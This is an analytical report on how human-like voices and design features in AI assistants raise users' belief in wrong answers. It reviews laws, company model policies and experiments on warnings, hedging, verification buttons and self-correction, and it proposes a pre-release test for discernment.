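Defenders of human-like design can object that its effects on belief are small and inconsistent. A small effect makes the problem less serious but doesn't remove it. If a voice led one more listener in a hundred to follow wrong advice, a million wrong answers would mislead 10,000 more people. The inconsistency is a better objection, because a company can hardly foresee an effect that researchers have trouble predicting. But this only excuses a company that has no evidence about its own product. A company that has found in its own tests that a voice makes people believe more wrong answers can't defend itself by citing mixed results from other voices.

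People also believe plain text too readily, as Gaiser and Utz's readers did when they rated false answers. Critics therefore can't assume that plain text doesn't mislead people, though the extra belief that a voice produces may still be harmful. Abercrombie and colleagues warn that a chatbot that gives one answer, instead of a ranked list like a search engine's, can seem expert enough to know the single correct response.

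Warning users that an answer is doubtful can make a system seem more human. A phrase such as "I'm not sure but..." gives that warning, but it also sounds like something a person would say. Hesitations in a synthetic voice have the same two effects. When warning users conflicts with making the system seem less human, the warning seems more important, since users may act on the answer.

Another objection is that deception, as philosophers usually define it, requires intent. By that definition, a company that only wants its AI to have a pleasant voice does not deceive anyone, even if some users end up believing too much. The company may still be dishonest if it knows about this effect and does nothing.

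The law often doesn't require intent to deceive. The US Federal Trade Commission can treat a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of seriously distorting people's behaviour. However, the ban applies only when the techniques cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it probably wouldn't cover a small rise in credibility.

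The most sympathetic objection is that many people need a voice because they can't read or can't see a screen. Abercrombie and colleagues oppose only "gratuitous" human-like features, and a voice that gives someone access to information is not gratuitous. But accessibility doesn't justify simulated breaths or expressions of affection, only a clear voice. *Mirages* mentions Wilson and Moore's 2017 recommendation that developers adjust a voice's pitch so that listeners recognise it as non-human. This might keep people from mistaking the system for a person without making them more careful about its answers. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that people followed an AI's medical recommendations about as often whether its voice sounded human or mechanical.

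Disclosures also need to reach these users, since a blind person can't read a notice beneath an avatar. The compliance company TrustArc reports that the EU's guidelines require disclosures to be accessible to people with disabilities.

### Fewer human-like features, or more safeguards?

Abercrombie and colleagues want designers to leave out human-like features unless there is a good reason for them. They also want researchers to stop treating resemblance to humans as a goal in itself and to describe their systems in less human terms. They accept that the setting matters, since shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner is less worrying than trusting a product sold as an oracle. They acknowledge that users may see a system as human-like even if its developers try to avoid it. Developers have a commercial reason not to avoid it, because human-like systems keep users more engaged.

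In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) see more to gain from such systems. They point out that language models often write more persuasively and empathetically than people, although the models have no true empathy. They ask whether developers should "lean into the human-like abilities" or "dehumanize" the systems (quoted in Bownds, 2025, *Benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*).

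In their own article for the University of Sydney, they argue that human-like agents can do a lot of good, for example by countering conspiracy theories or encouraging people to donate. They think it is unwise to rely on AI companies to hold back, and call for measures covering design, use and regulation. Akbulut and colleagues also think the effects of human-like AI are often benign, but warn that emotional attachment could lead to over-reliance and threaten users' privacy and autonomy.

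The benefits that Peter and colleagues describe come from persuasion, which can also spread false claims. An agent that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory does good because it tells them the truth. A human-like manner might also make a false story more convincing, so Peter and colleagues' case depends on safeguards that keep the agent accurate and its owner well-intentioned. Removing human-like features requires less trust in the owner but gives up some of the benefits, and there is little evidence that it makes people more careful about wrong answers.

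### What laws and company policies cover

By December 2026, several laws required companies to tell people that they were dealing with a machine. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how each company's models should behave, go further. The table shows how far each law and document addresses the three false beliefs.

| Law or policy | The system is a person | It has feelings | Its answers are more reliable than they are |
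|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | No | No |
| China's rules on human-like services | Yes, in the 2025 draft | Partly, through limits on emotional manipulation | Very little |
| Companion chatbot laws in California, Oregon and Washington | Yes | Partly, mainly for minors | No |
| Tennessee's SB 1580 | Indirectly | No | Only for false mental health credentials |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Yes, through its rules on honesty | Partly | Yes, in what the model says |
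| Anthropic's constitution | Yes | Partly | Yes, in what the model says |

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, it requires providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one directly. The law firm Stephenson Harwood lists chatbots, voice assistants, avatars and humanoid robots among the systems covered. Simple rule-based replies are outside the definition of AI, so the duty may not cover a scripted chatbot, however human it seems.

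Covington, another firm, explains that people must receive the notice by their first interaction. No notice is needed where it is obvious that the user is dealing with AI, an exception William Fry describes as narrow. The Commission has published guidelines on these rules, but they are not binding, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Article 50 also requires notice of systems that recognise users' emotions, but this requirement does not concern whether the AI has emotions.

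China's Interim Measures on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies issued them jointly, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. A December 2025 draft covered systems that imitate human personality, thinking and communication, and required a prominent notice that the user was dealing with AI, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The privacy professionals' association IAPP says such rules respond to concerns about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, especially among minors and older adults. These harms have more to do with users believing that a system cares about them than with users trusting its facts too much.

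In the United States, California's companion chatbot law has been in force since the start of 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027. Washington's definition of a companion chatbot, quoted by Mayer Brown (2026), includes "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial, but the law excludes general virtual assistants, according to the law firm Hunton. It would therefore probably not cover a smart speaker that reads out medical advice, which is closest to what most of the voice experiments tested.

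Washington's law also bans chatbots from claiming to be human and requires a reminder every three hours, or every hour for minors, according to *Washington Gov. Ferguson Signs HB 2225 Requiring AI Companion Chatbot Disclosures*. The law forbids manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as encouraging them to keep secrets from their parents. Sheppard Mullin points out that disclosure laws in California, Maine, New Jersey and Utah are not limited to companion chatbots.

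Tennessee's law comes closest to addressing reliability. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that since July the law has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. A false credential makes advice seem more expert than it is. The law still allows AI systems to use a warm voice if they don't claim a credential.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency now include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes address the problem of users trusting answers too much, at least when the model can detect its own uncertainty.

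Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), if a user confesses romantic feelings for the assistant, it should not reply that it feels "a special connection with you too". The recommended reply is warm, but neither claims nor denies that the assistant has feelings. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the newer version similar in philosophy, but regrets that it drops language about loving humanity and being curious. He argues that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

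Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks, even when a business has given it another name and personality. Nor should it create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, or express more confidence than it has. These rules are close to the premise that one can mislead people without saying anything false, but they apply to what Claude says, not to the voice or face a company gives it.

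OpenAI's 2025 document required the assistant to use only the preset voice chosen by the user or developer, and to vary its tone and pace only as a human speaker could. This rule allows the voice to sound completely human.

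## Design measures that help users judge an assistant's answers

A design measure helps users judge an assistant's answers only if it improves discernment, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A warning that lowers belief in right and wrong answers by the same amount doesn't improve discernment.

### Warnings that an assistant can make mistakes

The simplest measure is a general warning, such as ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes. Two German experiments published in 2026 examined how people judge a chatbot's advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The first, run in October 2023, tested a more specific warning. In it, 508 adults read a conversation with an invented chatbot called ChatAI, and half also read that its data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality.

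The warning did not significantly change how trustworthy people found ChatAI (equivalent to a *d* of about 0.14) or how credible they found its information (about 0.12). More than half of the participants failed a check of whether they remembered what they had read about ChatAI's data, but excluding them did not meaningfully change the results.

Everything ChatAI wrote was correct, so a warning that lowered belief would have done harm. The experiment can't show whether the same warning would have made people more careful about a wrong answer.

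Other researchers have found that general warnings have little effect. Metzger and colleagues reported in 2024 that telling people about possible inaccuracies did not affect their trust in a conversational agent, whereas an authoritative style increased it. In three experiments reported in *Always Check Important Information!*, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle found no consistent effect of disclaimers on how people judged AI-generated texts. Developers may achieve more by removing unjustified confidence from the answers than by adding a notice below them.

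In the second sunscreen experiment, run in February 2024 without a warning, 1,059 adults read the same information from ChatAI or a human scientist, either appearing gradually as in a chat or all at once. They found it more credible when it came from the scientist (5.38 out of 7, compared with 4.96 from ChatAI) and, for both sources, when it appeared gradually. Anderl and colleagues' typing chatbot had a similar advantage over static text. Showing a whole answer at once might therefore make people a little more careful, though this experiment also used only correct information.

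### Expressing doubt about a particular answer

An assistant can instead hedge, using words such as "probably" or "I'm not sure" to express doubt about one statement. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of placing hedges. The researchers either put them on exactly the statements they knew to be wrong or let the AI hedge when its own measure of uncertainty was high.

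| Statements | Accepted without hedging | Accepted with hedging |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers placed the hedges** | | |
| Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| Correct, not hedged | 79% | 74% |
| **The AI placed the hedges** | | |
| Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Correct, hedged by mistake | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |

Perfectly placed hedges doubled the gap in acceptance between correct and wrong statements, from 20 percentage points to 40. Acceptance of correct statements fell slightly, but the fall was not significant.

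The AI's own hedges were much less useful. It hedged 42 statements, 29 wrong and 13 correct. People became less willing to accept both kinds, but their willingness fell more than twice as much for the correct ones. If every statement had about the same number of ratings, the hedges led people to reject roughly as many correct statements as wrong ones. People also accepted slightly more of the errors that the AI had not hedged, perhaps because they took the lack of a hedge as a sign of confidence.

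The usefulness of hedging depends on how well the assistant recognises its own mistakes, which is still unreliable. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that the confidence language models express often does not match their internal confidence. When Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues adjusted the wording of explanations to fit a model's internal confidence, people became better at telling its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Longer explanations made people overestimate how accurate the answers were.

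The way an assistant expresses confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent of those that began "I am certain it's". A strong hedge is almost the same as giving no answer, so an assistant should use one only for claims it has good reason to doubt.

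Too many hedges could also lead users to ignore them. *The Scenic Route to Deception* (2026), which proposes spoken hedges for navigation assistants, warns that constant hedging may tire users and reduce their trust in reliable answers. If an assistant says "I'm not sure" about every medicine, the hedge is no more useful than a general warning for judging a particular answer.

### Giving users a way to check

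Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether people believe false information less when they have a chance to check it. The study's 477 participants were told they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one ready-made question and received a wrong answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

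Participants also had one of four setups for checking the answer. Some had no aid, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button to continue, and some could choose whether to click it.

People trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational, even though it was wrong. Liao and Sundar argue that the conversational style weakened the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. In an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, they emphasised social presence instead, so the explanation is less certain than the effect. With about 240 people per style, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect size (*d*) of about 0.26.

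A warning icon alone was not enough to reduce trust, according to the Penn State University article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Trust fell only among people who clicked a verification button, which nearly half did when they had the choice. The icon might still have a modest effect that the study missed, since each option had only about 120 participants. People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, but that can't explain a fall in trust among those who had to click.

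All of the answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether verification helps people tell accurate answers from false ones. A button that leads to good evidence should lower belief only in false answers, while one that merely makes people suspicious would lower belief in accurate ones too.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot suggested the right answer to half the questions and the wrong answer to the other half. Participants could search the web, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

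Most of the 199 participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. For all six questions, 82 opened ordinary websites, and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking. The chatbot had linked to only about 1 per cent of the ordinary pages they opened, which suggests that a list of links does little to encourage checking.

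People who opened more websites were no more accurate, but this may reflect the choice of questions more than the value of web searches. The researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading answers in search results, so a search could easily lead people to the same mistake. A link to a passage that settles the question should be more useful than a general search.

The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = .030), and Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the odds of agreeing with a right answer rose almost as much (p = .057). Warmth seems to have made people more willing to agree in general, with no clear sign that it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong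 ones.

Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate overall. However, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) found that fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 could make people worse at telling true political headlines from false ones. Current models are much better, but a "check this" button that queries the same model again may repeat the model's mistake.

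### Correcting a mistake afterwards

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared three ways of correcting a chatbot's earlier false claim. They recruited 120 people, though their statistics imply that they analysed data from 102. Participants made small talk with a chatbot called Drew, which then made a false claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew itself, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page.

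| Source of the correction | Fall in belief in the false claim | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, although groups of about 34 people are too small to rule out modest differences. People rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert when it corrected itself, with a *d* of about 0.6 for both ratings.

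In Sen and Lee's experiment, participants rated the chatbot, Drew, as more credible when it corrected its own error than when another source did. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to a chatbot's credibility. The experiment doesn't quite show this, because nobody rated Drew's credibility before the correction and no group received the error without a correction.

It isn't clear that Drew deserved the higher ratings. One participant wrote that "knowing he can correct misinformation makes me more confident in Drew", but the correction was scripted and was not evidence that Drew's next answer would be right. The better reason for an assistant to correct itself is that it can reach the person who heard the mistake, who may never see a correction on a web page.

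### An unsure answer about medication

Suppose someone with high blood pressure asks a voice assistant whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. They don't know the name of their blood pressure tablets, so the assistant can't look up how the two medicines interact. It could say:

> "It's best to check with a pharmacist before you take ibuprofen. The NHS website advises this for people on blood pressure medicine. I don't know which tablets you take, so I'm not sure whether ibuprofen is safe with them. I've put this on your screen."

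The NHS is Britain's National Health Service. The screen shows the spoken words all at once and highlights the sentence that begins "I'm not sure". Below them, it shows:

> Source: NHS website, page on ibuprofen
>
> Button 1: Show the passage about blood pressure medicine
>
> Button 2: Call a pharmacist
>
> Button 3: Photograph my tablet box

The evidence for these choices varies, and nobody has tested the complete design. In the table, "tested" means that an experiment measured how a similar choice affected belief or behaviour, and "inferred" means that the choice follows from comparisons between interfaces.

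| Choice | Status | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing doubt about one claim | Tested | Well-placed hedges widened the gap between acceptance of correct and wrong statements |
| Keeping the reply short | Tested | Longer explanations made people overestimate accuracy |
| Offering a button that shows the source | Tested on false answers only | People who clicked a verification button trusted the assistant less |
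| Naming the source aloud | Inferred | Listeners marked down weak sources they heard named, but not answers with no source |
| Providing a transcript | Inferred | Readers told accurate and false answers apart better than listeners did |
| Showing the transcript all at once | Inferred | People found text that appeared gradually more credible |
| Putting the instruction first | Untested | Listeners may forget or miss later details |
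| Highlighting the doubtful sentence | Untested | It shows readers what to check |
| Keeping an even tone of voice | Untested | The words already express the doubt |

The transcript may help less than the table suggests. Listeners in Cohn and colleagues' study could also read the words, but the voice still raised their accuracy ratings. A transcript may make a difference only if users go back and read it, which many won't do.

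Experts in a design workshop described in *Un-trusting the Chat* proposed other visual cues, including colour-coded sources and text labels for each source's relevance. These also need testing, because a reassuring colour beside a source could make people more likely to believe a wrong answer.

A synthetic voice could also express doubt through the way it speaks. According to *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026), people who are unsure tend to pause more, speak more slowly and end on a rising pitch. An assistant could imitate these cues only in doubtful sentences, but listeners might miss them or mistake them for a fault. Hesitating in every answer would be worse, because it would suggest doubt where there was none.

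### Speakers without a screen and users who can't read

A smart speaker without a screen can't show a transcript, so its reply has to end differently, perhaps with "I can read you the NHS advice or call a pharmacist. Which would you like?" The assistant could also offer to send the answer to the user's phone, but someone with a sore back who is already holding a packet of ibuprofen may not wait to read it.

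Listeners may also ask to hear the answer again. Repetition can make false statements seem true, as the Tübingen dissertation on voice similarity found for voices resembling the listener's own. If the assistant has to shorten the reply the second time, it should therefore leave out any guess about whether the medicines are safe together, and keep the reason for its doubt and the instruction to ask a pharmacist.

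An assistant that reads out the NHS advice gives listeners more detail but no independent way to check its answer. They hear the advice in the same voice as the answer and can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. A pharmacist can catch mistakes that the assistant would repeat.

Many blind people can use a transcript with a screen reader, software that reads text aloud and lets them go back sentence by sentence. A highlighted sentence needs a label that the software can read, such as "not sure", because these users can't rely on colour.

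A transcript is little help to someone who can see but can't read. A button beside each sentence could replay it aloud, and a sentence about tablets could have a picture of the box next to it. For medication labels, blind participants in *Say It My Way* preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools, so an easy way to reach a person may matter more than any of these features. All of these suggestions are untested.

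### A test before release

Developers can test the complete design by giving people the same accurate and false answers in every interface. For this assistant, they would need to test at least static text, voice alone, and voice with the screen. If the product has an avatar, they would also need a separate group for it.

The test should use questions that people really ask. For each one, the developer prepares an accurate answer and a false answer of similar length and style. The false answers should include mistakes the assistant has made, because invented errors can be too easy to spot. Some false answers should contradict themselves, so that readers can catch them by looking back, and others should be detectable only by checking the source.

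The developer then randomly assigns each person to one interface and gives them equal numbers of accurate and false answers. Nobody gets both the accurate and the false answer to the same question, and each answer appears equally often in every interface.

In a test of hedging, the assistant has to choose which answers to hedge, as it would after release. If the developer hedges only the false answers, the test will measure how well perfectly placed hedges work, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* suggests that the assistant's own hedges may work much less well.

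After each answer, participants rate how accurate, authentic and believable it is. The developer calculates discernment from these ratings, along with the signal detection measure that Higham and colleagues recommend. Participants also decide what a fictional patient should do, with a small payment for each good decision. This measures reliance without putting anyone's health at risk, and the developer can calculate discernment for behaviour in the same way as for ratings:

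*discernment in reliance = share of accurate answers followed − share of false answers followed*

The software should record whether people replay the answer, open the source or look elsewhere, as Yazan and colleagues' browser extension did. Afterwards, the developer has to tell participants which answers were false.

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 0.2 points in discernment, roughly what Gaiser and Utz found with a voice, a developer would need to test about 250 people per interface. Detecting a loss of 0.1 points would take nearly 1,000. These figures are based on a standard deviation between people of about 0.8 points, which is inferred from Gaiser and Utz's results when each person judged six answers. If each person judged more answers, the developer would need fewer people.

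The developer should decide before the test how large a loss of discernment would stop the release. Suppose people follow 80 per cent of accurate answers and 50 per cent of false ones with text, and 84 and 62 per cent with the voice. Discernment in reliance, the gap between the two rates, falls from 30 percentage points to 22. If 2 per cent of the assistant's answers are wrong, people using the voice follow 39,200 more correct answers per million answers given, but also 2,400 more wrong ones. That might be acceptable for recipes. For medication, following a wrong answer can do far more harm than ignoring a correct one, so the developer should set a stricter limit and analyse those questions separately.

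The participants should include older people, blind people and people who have trouble reading, with enough in each group to detect a serious problem. Some should listen while cooking or doing another task, as people do at home. A smaller trial of live conversations can then show whether follow-up questions help users find mistakes or give the assistant more chances to persuade them. The developer needs to repeat the main test after any major change to the model or the voice, since hedges that suit one model's mistakes may not suit another's.
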